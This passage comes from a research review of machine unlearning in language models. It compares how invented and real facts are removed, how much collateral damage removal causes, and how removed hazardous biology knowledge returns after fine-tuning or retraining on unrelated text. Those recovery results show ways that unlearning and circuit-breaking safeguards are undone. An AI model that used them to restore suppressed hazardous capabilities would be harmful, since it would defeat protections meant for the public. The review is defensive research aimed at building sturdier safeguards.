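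Accuracy on the forget set fell in both cases, but the results differed on MMBench, a test of general abilities such as recognising objects and understanding charts. The model lost at most about 10% of its original MMBench performance after forgetting the fictional people, and over 90% after forgetting the celebrities. The original score was probably about 75, since Kawakami and colleagues report 75.1 before unlearning in another experiment. A loss of over 90% would leave a score below 8, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to almost anything.

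It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the targets. Kawakami and colleagues state that they used LoRA for the fictional people, but don't say whether they did for the celebrities. If the celebrity runs changed the full weights, they could have damaged the model far more. The celebrity set was also smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain the greater harm.

Two of their other results show how much such choices can matter. In one, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score only from 75.1 to 71.1 when it could change both the language model and the component that passes it information from images. When it could change only the language model, the score fell to 48.8. In the other, they divided the 50 fictional people into five groups and had the model forget one group after another. By the end, its general abilities were almost completely gone, whereas forgetting the same number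 of fictional people from the same kind of dataset all at once had reduced them by at most about 10%. Forgetting an arbitrary target can evidently do as much damage as forgetting the celebrities did, depending on how the unlearning is done.

In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) conclude that fine-tuned knowledge is more vulnerable than pretrained knowledge, which at first seems to be the opposite result. They compared 20 TOFU authors, fine-tuned into Llama-2-7B, with 20 celebrities the model knew from pretraining. There were 20 questions about each person. ChatGPT wrote the celebrity questions from Wikipedia, and the researchers kept only those the model answered correctly. They then had the model forget one person at a time and averaged the results over each group of 20.

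The experiment used five methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO with a retain term, KL minimisation (which keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original) and preference optimization (which trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know"). When the target was a celebrity, the model's knowledge of other people and its more general knowledge followed a similar trend under all five methods. When the target was an invented author, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimization damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than general knowledge, but gradient ascent and NPO did not.

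So the vulnerable knowledge was about people the model was supposed to remember, which is compatible with the results of Kawakami and colleagues. Unlearning an invented author might badly damage what the model knows about other invented authors and do very little harm to anything else. Maini and colleagues also saw this pattern with gradient difference on TOFU.

The choice of retain set may have contributed. Ma and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, which directly protect the kind of knowledge a model learns in pretraining but not its knowledge of the other invented authors. All three methods that showed the extra damage use a retain set, and gradient ascent, which doesn't use one, didn't show the damage. But NPO had a retain term and didn't show it either, so the choice of retain set can't be the whole explanation.

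Some of the damage also looks like suppression. In a related experiment on the chat version of the model, preference optimization lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for other invented authors from 0.98 to 0.08. But the probability it gave to the correct answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.72, and its accuracy at picking the right answer from a list went from 63% to 59%. The model had apparently learned to say it didn't know when asked about any invented author, though its knowledge of them was mostly intact.

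Another comparison suggests there may be no general rule about which kind of target causes more damage when unlearned. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning methods with *knowledge editing*, a family of techniques for changing particular facts in a model. They used editing for unlearning by replacing the original answers with "I don't know". The real target was 40 facts about the world that the models knew from pretraining, and the invented one was 20 facts from fictitious sales and employment contracts, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods, restricts its changes to directions in the weights that should leave other knowledge unchanged.

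The table shows how much the models' answers overlap with the correct ones, first for the facts they should forget and then for similar facts they should keep. If unlearning works well, the first number is low and the second is high.

| Method | Model | Real facts: forget / keep | Invented contracts: forget / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Llama-2-7B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient ascent | Mistral-7B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
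| Preference optimization | Llama-2-7B | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| Preference optimization | Mistral-7B | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| AlphaEdit | Mistral-7B | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Gradient ascent fits the usual finding that real facts are harder to unlearn. It made both models unusable when the targets were real facts but left them fairly usable when the targets were the contracts. With AlphaEdit, the real facts were easier to unlearn. With preference optimization, the result reversed between models. The method worked better on the contracts in Llama and on the real facts in Mistral.

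These numbers don't isolate the effect of pretraining either. The real forget set was twice as large and came from a smaller collection (40 of 217 facts, against 20 of 400). The contracts are also highly structured, so the facts to keep may resemble the facts to forget more closely than in a mixed set of world facts. That might explain AlphaEdit's poor results on the contracts, but it makes gradient ascent's better results there more surprising.

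### Where the agreement is weak

| Study | Invented and real targets | Outcome | Result | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Birth years; Years, MMLU and WMDP | Recovery after retraining | Below 35% for invented facts with two of three methods, at least 88% for real facts with all three | Only one invented dataset; no untaught control for real facts |
| Chew and colleagues | Invented and real people; invented and real landmarks | Speed of forgetting | Invented targets collapsed in the first epoch, real ones faded slowly | LoRA throughout; no control for ordinary forgetting |
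| Kawakami and colleagues | 50 fictional people; 20 celebrities | Loss of general ability | At most about 10% for invented people, over 90% for celebrities | Different numbers of people; possibly different weights updated |
| Ma and colleagues | 20 invented authors; 20 celebrities | Damage to other people compared with general knowledge | Extra damage to other invented authors with three of five methods | Retain set protected only general knowledge |
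| Li, Wang and colleagues | 20 contract facts; 40 world facts | Overlap with answers to forget and to keep | Direction depended on the method and the model | Different sizes and subjects |

The results on speed and recovery both suggest that invented facts are easier to unlearn, but they come from different teams working with different kinds of model. No one has yet brought both targets in a pair to the same level of forgetting, measured the damage and then tried to recover them, so it is unclear whether the facts that models forget fastest also stay forgotten.

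The evidence on damage is the least consistent. The answer depends on whether researchers measure general abilities or knowledge close to the target, and the results of Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that a different method can reverse it. The 90% loss in PULSE is a poor guide to how much damage forgetting something real usually causes. With the right settings, several methods in the other studies removed answers about real things from a model's outputs and left much of the rest in place.

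All five comparisons also change two things at once. Their arbitrary targets are invented facts learned in fine-tuning, and their meaningful targets are real facts learned in pretraining. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to add real facts learned only in fine-tuning, or invented facts learned in pretraining. Some models have already learned invented facts this way, since *Behemoth* trains models entirely on synthetic data and LACUNA mixes invented people into something close to pretraining. If those facts came back after unlearning as readily as the dates in Years did, the stage of training would be the more likely cause of the difference. If they stayed lost, as the birth years did, the cause would more likely be the facts themselves.

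## Is entanglement with general capability the reason?

Researchers usually attribute the differences between invented and real facts to entanglement. A model learns invented facts late and separately, so an unlearning method can remove them without changing much else. The model learns real facts together with everything else it knows, and the weights that hold a fact about virology may also help it answer ordinary biology questions. If a method changes those weights, the model loses knowledge it should keep, but if the method only blocks the answer, someone can still recover the fact.

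This explanation combines a claim about damage with a claim about recovery. The evidence for the first is much better, although most of the damage is to knowledge close to the target rather than to general capability.

### A proof that removing pretrained knowledge has a cost

Chew and colleagues support the claim about damage with a mathematical argument. Write $\theta_0$ for the model's original weights and $\theta_u$ for its weights after unlearning. The score $s_{\text{target}}(\theta)$ measures how well a model knows the material it should forget, and $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta)$ measures how well it knows other material. Unlearning succeeds when the target score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, so the score has to fall by at least

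$$\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(\theta_0) - \tau$$

The *retention cost* is the accompanying loss of other knowledge, $s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(\theta_u)$.

If a model learned the target through fine-tuning, restoring the original weights $\theta_0$ removes it, because the original model never learned it. The restored model also loses no capability relative to the original, because the two are identical.

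Pretrained knowledge is already in $\theta_0$, so the weights have to move away from it. Let $\delta = \theta_u - \theta_0$ be the change and $\|\delta\|$ its length. Chew and colleagues assume that the target score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of movement, which means the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. They also assume that the original model is close to its best on the held-out material, so that even the most favourable small change improves the held-out score by at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit. Finally, they assume a penalty. Any movement, whatever its direction, costs the held-out score at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$ on top of this first-order effect. Together, the assumptions give

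$$\text{cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \varepsilon_0\|\delta\| \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

where the last step puts in the shortest movement that achieves the forgetting. The result is positive as long as $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2K$.

Suppose the target score has to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so that $\gamma = 0.4$, and let $K = 1$, $\mu = 2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$. The weights must move at least 0.4. At that distance, the penalty is at least 0.16 and the improvement is at most 0.04, so the held-out score falls by at least 0.12. Doubling the required fall in the target score to 0.8 raises the minimum loss to 0.56, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

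This proof depends mostly on the penalty, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues introduce the penalty as a formal version of the idea that pretrained knowledge is entangled with other useful knowledge, and they acknowledge that it is "a strong assumption". A model has billions of weights, which can be moved in a vast number of directions. If just one direction left the held-out score unchanged, $\mu$ would have to be zero and the bound would disappear. Researchers want to know whether such a direction exists for virology.

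The bound also depends heavily on $K$. With $K = 2$ and everything else unchanged, the minimum loss drops from 0.12 to 0.02. The proof therefore allows removal with very little loss if the target score is sensitive enough to small changes in the weights.

The result for fine-tuned knowledge is correct but applies to few real tasks. It applies to Deeb and Roger's birth-year test, which required removing all the birth years while keeping knowledge of general exam subjects, so the original Llama would have passed perfectly. It doesn't apply to TOFU, which requires removing knowledge of two invented authors while keeping knowledge of the other 198. The original Llama has no knowledge of any of the 200, so reverting to it would remove everything the model was supposed to keep from fine-tuning.

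The comparison also slightly favors fine-tuned knowledge, because somebody kept a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning. A model retrained from scratch without any virology would also show no loss of other capabilities, if we measured the loss against that same model. The saved copy is useful in practice, but we can infer little from it about how the model stores the two kinds of knowledge, and none of the usual unlearning methods works by restoring the old weights.

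Some results in the same paper show no loss of accuracy on the subjects the model was meant to keep. Chew and colleagues applied gradient difference to real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that LLaVA-1.5-7B knew from pretraining. On fill-in-the-blank questions without images, accuracy fell from 71% to 0% on the subjects to forget and rose from 66% to 88% on the subjects to keep. The rise probably occurred because the model had room to improve and learned to answer this kind of question by training on the retain set. On multiple-choice questions about the subjects to keep, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% without images and from 72% to 48% with them. So the same unlearned model can show a gain or a considerable loss, depending on the question format. These gains and losses are all on subjects in the retain set, so they don't measure how much the model lost on subjects it was trained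 neither to forget nor to keep.

### Invented facts can be entangled too

If entanglement makes real facts hard to unlearn, invented facts should become harder to unlearn when researchers entangle them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the text used to teach them.

One of their datasets contains 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 invented people. They fine-tuned some copies of a model on short texts with one fact each, and others on paragraphs that combined all the facts about one person. Every copy was trained on three wordings of each fact. The unlearning method then had to remove 100 randomly chosen facts and leave the other 762 alone.

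Wu and colleagues unlearned with increasing strength and recorded what share of each kind of knowledge was left at every step. Their score is the area under the curve when the share of retained knowledge left is plotted against the share of target knowledge left. A perfect method would score 1, and one that destroys both kinds at the same rate would score 0.5. The table gives the scores for gradient ascent.

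| How the model learned the facts | What it had to forget | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts | Scattered facts | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs that run the facts together | Scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact | Scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Paragraphs that run the facts together | Everything about ten people | 0.56 | 0.55 |

When the model had learned the facts from run-together paragraphs, gradient ascent couldn't separate the facts to forget from the facts to keep. It did much better when each fact had its own sentence, even though the paragraph still covered the same person. It also did better when it had to remove everything about a person, so that no paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep.

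Another possible reason for the poor result with paragraphs is that the unlearning texts always stated one fact at a time, so they resembled the separate training texts more than the paragraphs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the scores also improved when the model had learned from the same paragraphs and only the choice of facts to forget was different.

The pattern was broadly similar for two other methods and for a third model, Qwen3-4B, although some differences were small. On a version of TOFU, run-together text lowered the score for gradient ascent in Llama only from 0.63 to 0.58.

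This is probably the cleanest evidence that entanglement matters. The facts were all invented and the model learned them in fine-tuning, yet unlearning could go reasonably well or fail completely depending on how the text was written. Entanglement can therefore arise without pretraining, even among invented facts. Most real biographies look more like the run-together paragraphs than like lists of separate facts, so entanglement may well make real facts harder to unlearn too. Wu and colleagues leave that question for future work, because outsiders can't see the pretraining data of existing models and pretraining a new one on controlled text would cost too much.

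DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), puts the overlap into the forget set itself. It has five documents about 120 invented professors. Each document describes the same 60 professors in its own style, such as interviews or career timelines, plus 12 who appear nowhere else. Llama-3-8B is trained on all five documents and then has to unlearn one. It should lose the information about the 12 professors found only in that document and keep the information about the 60 shared ones.

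A reference model trained without that document does this almost perfectly, scoring 5.2 out of 100 on the professors to forget and 98.3 on the shared ones. Jeung and colleagues tested nine versions of existing unlearning methods. These left scores of 24 to 55 on the professors to forget and reduced the score on shared knowledge from 98.6 to between 33.5 and 74.0.

Much of this apparently severe entanglement has a simpler cause. The shared professors take up five sixths of the document to be forgotten, so gradient ascent trained the model directly against facts it was supposed to keep. A loss would be expected even without assuming anything about shared weights. The professors who appear only in the other four documents are a better test, and the model lost a good deal of its knowledge about them too. But the researchers continued each run until the score on those professors fell below 70,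 so the size of that loss partly reflects their stopping rule.

The average score on six standard tests of general ability, including MMLU, was 40.3 before unlearning and between 35.8 and 40.3 afterwards. All nine methods did far more damage to facts about other invented professors than to anything the model had learned in pretraining, as gradient difference did on TOFU.

### Harmless questions near a hazardous subject

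The same pattern appears when researchers remove real hazardous knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, took keywords from the material to be removed and had a language model write harmless questions based on them. They discarded any question that could be answered from the removed material. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless response.

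One test used the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released after removing hazardous biology knowledge with RMU. On 105 harmless questions near the subject, the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the unlearned model's answers received the lowest grade, compared with none of the original model's. The unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Its MMLU accuracy, though, fell by only about one percentage point.

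Ko and colleagues also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. For RMU, the answers to 98.7% of the resulting questions received the lowest grade. This figure does not estimate how often users would run into the problem, because the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers. The 46% figure is a better guide, though it covers only questions built around keywords from the removed text.

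Three other methods removed answers about topics such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B. After this removal, between 32% and 75% of the model's answers to nearby questions received the lowest grade. These methods also did more harm to general ability. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 6.7 to between 5.1 and 6.0, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make the damage look more local than it is.

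If hazardous and harmless knowledge were inseparable, restoring the harmless knowledge would also bring back the hazardous knowledge. Ko and colleagues tested this on a model unlearned with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on unrelated answers. They trained the model further on harmless questions that it had started to answer badly. One kind of training raised the average grade on the nearby harmless questions from 3.5 to 7.2, about its original level, but 90% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmful again. The other kind raised the grade to 7.5, and only 10% of responses to harmful requests were harmful.

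The two repairs worked about equally well on harmless questions but had very different effects on harmful ones, which suggests that performance on the two is fairly loosely linked, at least in this model. The first repair trained the model to imitate the original's predictions, which may have restored its old willingness to answer along with its knowledge. In both cases, training on harmless questions brought back some harmful answers, so those answers had been at least partly suppressed. Both repaired models also still had weak spots. A new search found questions on which 65% of the less harmful model's answers got the lowest grade.

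Ko and colleagues also tried adding the problem questions to the retain set and restarting the unlearning from scratch. After one round, the model still gave no harmful answers, and the share of lowest grades on nearby questions fell from 38% to 8%. This is partly because many of those questions were now in the retain set. But after a second round, which included the same questions, the share rose to 65%. Because the damage varied this much between runs with the same target, a large part of it must come from the procedure.

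### A damaged answer isn't always lost knowledge

When an unlearned model can't answer a harmless question, it may have lost the knowledge, or something in the question may have disrupted its answer. Only lost knowledge is good evidence that the target and the retained knowledge share weights. The benchmark BLUR, by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), helps distinguish these explanations because it puts unrelated forget and retain material in the same prompt.

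In one example, the prompt asks a virology question and then asks for Euler's theorem, a result in number theory. When asked about the theorem alone, a Zephyr model unlearned with a version of gradient ascent stated most of it, with some meaningless symbols mixed in. When the virology question came first, the model's answer contained nothing useful about the theorem.

The same thing happened on average. Hu and colleagues compared the unlearned models' answers to retain questions with those of the original model, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. For gradient ascent on hazardous biology and chemistry, adding a forget question lowered the overlap from 0.23 to 0.06. For Harry Potter trivia, it fell from 0.31 to 0.14. Part of the drop comes from asking two questions at once, because the original model also words its answers differently then, as it did when stating the theorem in the example.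 Hu and colleagues don't report how much the original model's overlap falls, so it is hard to say how much of the drop unlearning caused.

Their other test changed less of the prompt. In MMLU questions, they replaced a wrong answer with a term common in the forget set, so a question about abstract algebra might have the name of a viral enzyme as an option. The correct answer and the knowledge needed to find it stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for a model unlearned with RMU, but changed by only about one percentage point with gradient ascent and NPO.

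The term seems to have triggered the disruption that RMU trains into the model, since entanglement with virology would not plausibly cause RMU to erase algebra. Some of the damage that Ko and colleagues found with RMU probably has the same cause, because they built their questions from keywords in the removed text. A test of entanglement should therefore include questions about neighbouring knowledge that avoid the target's vocabulary. It could also repeat the questions after cancelling the disruption inside the model, as other researchers have done for hazardous questions. If the model could then answer the harmless questions correctly, it had not lost that knowledge.

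### Popular and rare facts

Real facts also differ in how often a model has seen them. The capital of France appears in many documents, while the discoverer of a particular pulsar may appear in very few. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare real facts with each other. Its benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions based on Wikidata, ranked by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

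They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the questions and then had it forget either the most popular 10% or the rarest 10%. The facts to keep are the 80% in between. The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rare facts: forget / keep | Popular facts: forget / keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
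| Gradient ascent | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. The strongest evidence appears to be from gradient ascent, where the overlap on facts to keep fell to 0.41 for popular facts but only to 0.87 for rare ones. But the model also forgot far more of the popular facts, so the damage wasn't compared at equal amounts of forgetting. With NPO, the model lost about 2.7 points of retained knowledge per 10 points of forgetting for popular facts and 2.6 for rare ones, which is practically the same.

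A closer match comes from a run in which the forget set was 15% of the facts and the researchers varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. At one learning rate, NPO reduced the popular facts to 0.06 and left 0.22 of the retained knowledge. At a higher one, it reduced the rare facts to 0.05 and left 0.19. By then the model had lost almost everything, so this match doesn't rule out a difference at milder settings. But it gives no sign that removing popular facts does more damage to retained knowledge when the amount of forgetting is equal. RMU's results support the paper's conclusion better, because RMU removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones and still did slightly more damage.

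The results also depend on the model. In Gemma 7B, gradient ascent hardly affected the popular facts, which fell from 0.91 to 0.85, while the rare ones fell from 0.46 to 0.25. Removing the rare facts did more damage there, again probably because the model forgot more of them.

Llama 3.1 8B largely kept its general ability whichever facts the methods removed. At the 10% setting, MMLU accuracy fell by about two percentage points at most, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by four or five. Even gradient ascent on the popular facts, which eliminated more than half of the model's retained answers, lowered MMLU accuracy only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

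If entanglement with general capability were the main obstacle, these scores should have dropped whenever a method removed well-known facts. In this study and the others, the methods damaged knowledge close to the target much more than general capability. The main exception is the collapse that Kawakami and colleagues saw when they trained a model to forget celebrities, though the training settings may have caused much of it.

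### Rival explanations

Entanglement is an even weaker explanation of why forgotten facts come back. If connections to other knowledge protected a fact, the isolated dates that Deeb and Roger used should have behaved like the invented birth years, but retraining recovered the dates about as well as it recovered hazardous biology. Much of the forgotten material also came back even after RMU had ruined the model's performance on the retain set, which doesn't fit well with the idea that methods merely suppress facts to spare other knowledge.

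One alternative is that fine-tuning is shallow. A short round of training moves the weights a small distance in a fairly consistent direction, and gradient ascent on the same facts may move them back. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces that researchers can detect from unrelated text, which suggests part of the change is simple and easy to find. This explanation accounts for the contrast between the birth years and the dates, since both are lists of isolated facts and differ mainly in when the model learned them. It also fits the fast collapse of invented people and landmarks that Chew and colleagues saw in the first epoch.

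But recently learned facts aren't always easy to remove. When a model had just learned facts from run-together paragraphs, Wu and colleagues couldn't separate those facts. The rare facts in UNLamb also count against this explanation. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.05 on the rarest 15% of the questions and 0.54 on the most popular 15%, so it must have learned nearly all the rare facts in fine-tuning. Gradient ascent and NPO still removed less of them than of the popular facts. Training may have to be narrow as well as recent to be easy to undo, and fine-tuning on 11,600 varied facts isn't very narrow.

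Repetition could also make real facts harder to remove, without any entanglement. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on one wording of each fact to forget with models trained on three. In Llama-2-7B, the additional wordings lowered the score for gradient ascent from 0.62 to 0.56. In Gemma, using several wordings for the facts to *keep* raised the score from 0.57 to 0.69. The models trained on more wordings also had more exposure to the facts, so either variety or repetition could be responsible. Well-known facts appear in pretraining data both often and in many wordings.

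Random facts may also lack the structure that would let recovery spread from one fact to another. Someone who has forgotten when Pac-Man came out can make a good guess from knowing what arcade games were like. If retraining on other dates restores a model's use of such clues, it may work out some of the held-out dates again without having stored them. Aidan Li's name gives no clue to a birth year, so recovery can't spread to it from other birth years in this way.

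Hu and colleagues have evidence that related text helps unlearned models recover the removed answers. They trained unlearned models further on text that didn't contain the answers and compared three degrees of relatedness. For hazardous biology and chemistry removed by gradient ascent, the overlap with the original answers rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after training on closely related text, but only to 0.17 after general college biology and 0.15 after "lorem ipsum" filler. For facts about famous people, however, text about car brands worked almost as well as text about films and celebrities. Hu and colleagues reasonably left TOFU out of this test because relatedness is hard to grade when all the facts are fictitious, so the test can't show whether the result differs for invented facts.

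But recovery can't require shared structure, because most of the birth years were recovered after RMU, and they share no structure beyond the form of the question. Clues from other knowledge might still raise the recovery rates for real facts somewhat.

To decide between these explanations, researchers need to separate the source of the facts from when the model learned them. The table sorts the main targets by both.

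| | Learned in fine-tuning | Learned in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | TOFU; birth years in Deeb and Roger; family facts in Wu and colleagues; professors in Jeung and colleagues | Synthetic data in *Behemoth*; personal details in LACUNA (continued pretraining) |
| Real | Books and news in MUSE; OFFSIDE; most rare facts in Borisiuk and colleagues | WMDP; dates of events in Deeb and Roger; people and landmarks in Chew and colleagues; popular facts in Borisiuk and colleagues (then fine-tuned as well) |

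Most of the evidence in this debate comes from the top-left and bottom-right cells, so new evidence would be most useful from the other two.

The rare facts in UNLamb would be a convenient place to start. They are real, the model learned nearly all of them in fine-tuning, and the popular facts provide a comparison in the same format. Borisiuk and colleagues measured what the model still answered after unlearning but didn't try to recover the forgotten answers. A retraining test on both sets would fill much of that gap with little effort.

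LACUNA is particularly useful for studying invented facts learned in pretraining, because Boglioni and colleagues control which weights learn about each group of invented people. They could teach two groups through the same weights and see whether forgetting one damages the model's knowledge of the other. This would test entanglement directly instead of inferring it from the damage.

### Can dual-use knowledge be separated at all?

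All of this assumes that knowledge divides into a dangerous part to remove and a harmless part to keep. That may be wrong for dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten how to make biological weapons should still know whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a possible weapon.

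The forget set for hazardous biology has the same problem on a large scale. Ko and colleagues began with 1,000 harmless questions built from keywords in 200 of its samples. After removing questions that were invalid or could be answered from the forget set, they had only 105 left. They attribute this to the large amount of harmless material in the research papers in the forget set. For the set of openly harmful answers about drugs and weapons, 161 of 200 questions passed the same filter. A method that removed everything in the biology papers would therefore also remove many harmless answers.

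Harmful skills are even harder to separate from useful ones. Attacking a computer system and repairing one both require reading code, finding mistakes in it and writing programs that work. A developer could remove facts about particular weaknesses from a model and still leave it able to find new ones. Removing that ability would probably make the model worse at programming, however precise the method.

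This objection is strongest for broad skills and weakest for specific facts. Shone and Dunlap deleted most of the ordinary facts they tested, which suggests that at least some individual facts can be separated from general capability. Hazardous knowledge includes both skills and facts, and a developer may be able to remove the details that only an attacker would need, even if the general skills remain.

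When the same knowledge serves both harmful and harmless purposes, losing the harmless use isn't a fault in the unlearning method. A model never trained on the virology papers would also be worse at answering some questions about vaccines. To judge a method fairly, researchers would have to subtract the losses such a model would have and count only the rest against the method.

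## Can there be a reference model that never learned the real knowledge?

TOFU's reference model needs only one more round of fine-tuning because, as *ICCU* (2026) notes, the invented facts are absent from pretraining. A reference model that never learned virology would need a new pretraining run on text without virology.

Few public researchers attempt such runs. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the runs take more time and money than most academic and non-profit groups have. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford them but reveal little about their pretraining.

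Unlearning studies often have to assume how an ignorant model would score. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), for example, aims for 25% on WMDP, the score expected from random guessing. But an ignorant model might score higher. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model could learn that habit from other exams without reading any virology, so a method that lowers the score to 25% may be suppressing more than knowledge of the subject.

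### What the model must not have read

It isn't obvious which text to leave out. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate two goals. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set $F$. Unlearning, as they use the word, removes a whole concept, of which $F$ is only a sample. If $F_{\text{full}}$ is everything in the training data $D$ that concerns the concept, the two reference models are

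$$\Theta_{D \setminus F} \quad\text{and}\quad \Theta_{D \setminus F_{\text{full}}}$$

For virology, these would be very different models. The one on the left was trained on all but a few thousand papers, so it may have learned nearly as much virology as the original. The one on the right was trained on no virology. It might still answer some questions correctly by generalising from other biology, and by this definition an unlearned model should answer them too.

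Triantafillou and colleagues accept that it may be impossible in practice to list all of $F_{\text{full}}$. Relevant text can appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from short quotations in them.

They also measured how much the thoroughness of the filter matters. They pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medicine out of them, either by dropping whole documents or by removing individual medical tokens. At the largest size, dropping documents worsened the prediction of medical text as much as cutting the compute for ordinary training by a factor of about 30. Removing tokens worsened it as much as cutting the compute by a factor of more than 7,000. An unlearned model could therefore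 match the document-filtered one and still retain a fair amount of medical knowledge.

### Models pretrained without the biology papers

The most thorough attempt to build such models for hazardous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they had a language model list key terms from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, then used those terms to filter the training data. The stronger of their two filters removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed these documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

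They also made the test harder to pass by guessing. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. For a separate set of 1,076 questions, they scored the text of each answer on its own instead of showing the model all four together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this second set.

On the multiple-choice set, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*. This method is applied after pretraining and, somewhat like RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably count circuit breaking's lower score as a safety advantage. But if the filtered models answer as an ignorant model would, circuit breaking pushed the score below the level of ignorance. The filter may also have missed some virology, which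 would make the filtered models' score too high, but their chance-level results on the other set suggest that they learned little of it.

The models differed much more after further training. The researchers fine-tuned them on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as resistant as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

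A second test used ordinary Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology. The circuit-breaking models quickly recovered their ability to answer the hazardous questions, while the filtered models didn't improve. The Wikipedia text therefore can't have taught the answers, so the circuit-breaking models must already have had them. TOFU's reference model served as the same kind of comparison when extra training brought back the names of invented authors.

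Another experiment shows why this control is necessary. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content. They expected training on the rewritten papers to make the true facts harder for models to learn, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. So a higher WMDP score after retraining doesn't necessarily mean a model has recovered any facts.

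Deeb and Roger had no such control for their WMDP results, but these models could serve as one. O'Brien and colleagues have released them and suggest using them as a testbed for unlearning. A researcher could unlearn the biology from the unfiltered model, retrain both it and a filtered model on the same questions, and test both on the remaining questions. The filtered model's gain would come from new learning or better guessing, so only the unlearned model's additional gain would count as recovery.

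The filtered models lacked the hazardous facts but could still use information in the prompt, so they could answer hazardous questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer who filters the training text gets a model that can't help legitimate virologists either. Two other methods train on all the text but try to confine the target knowledge to a part of the model that can later be deleted.

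Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their method selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words. Articles labelled as biology passed through the whole model but updated only the reserved weights. A tenth of the other articles passed through with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

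They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter had removed only the biology articles, and a strict one had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

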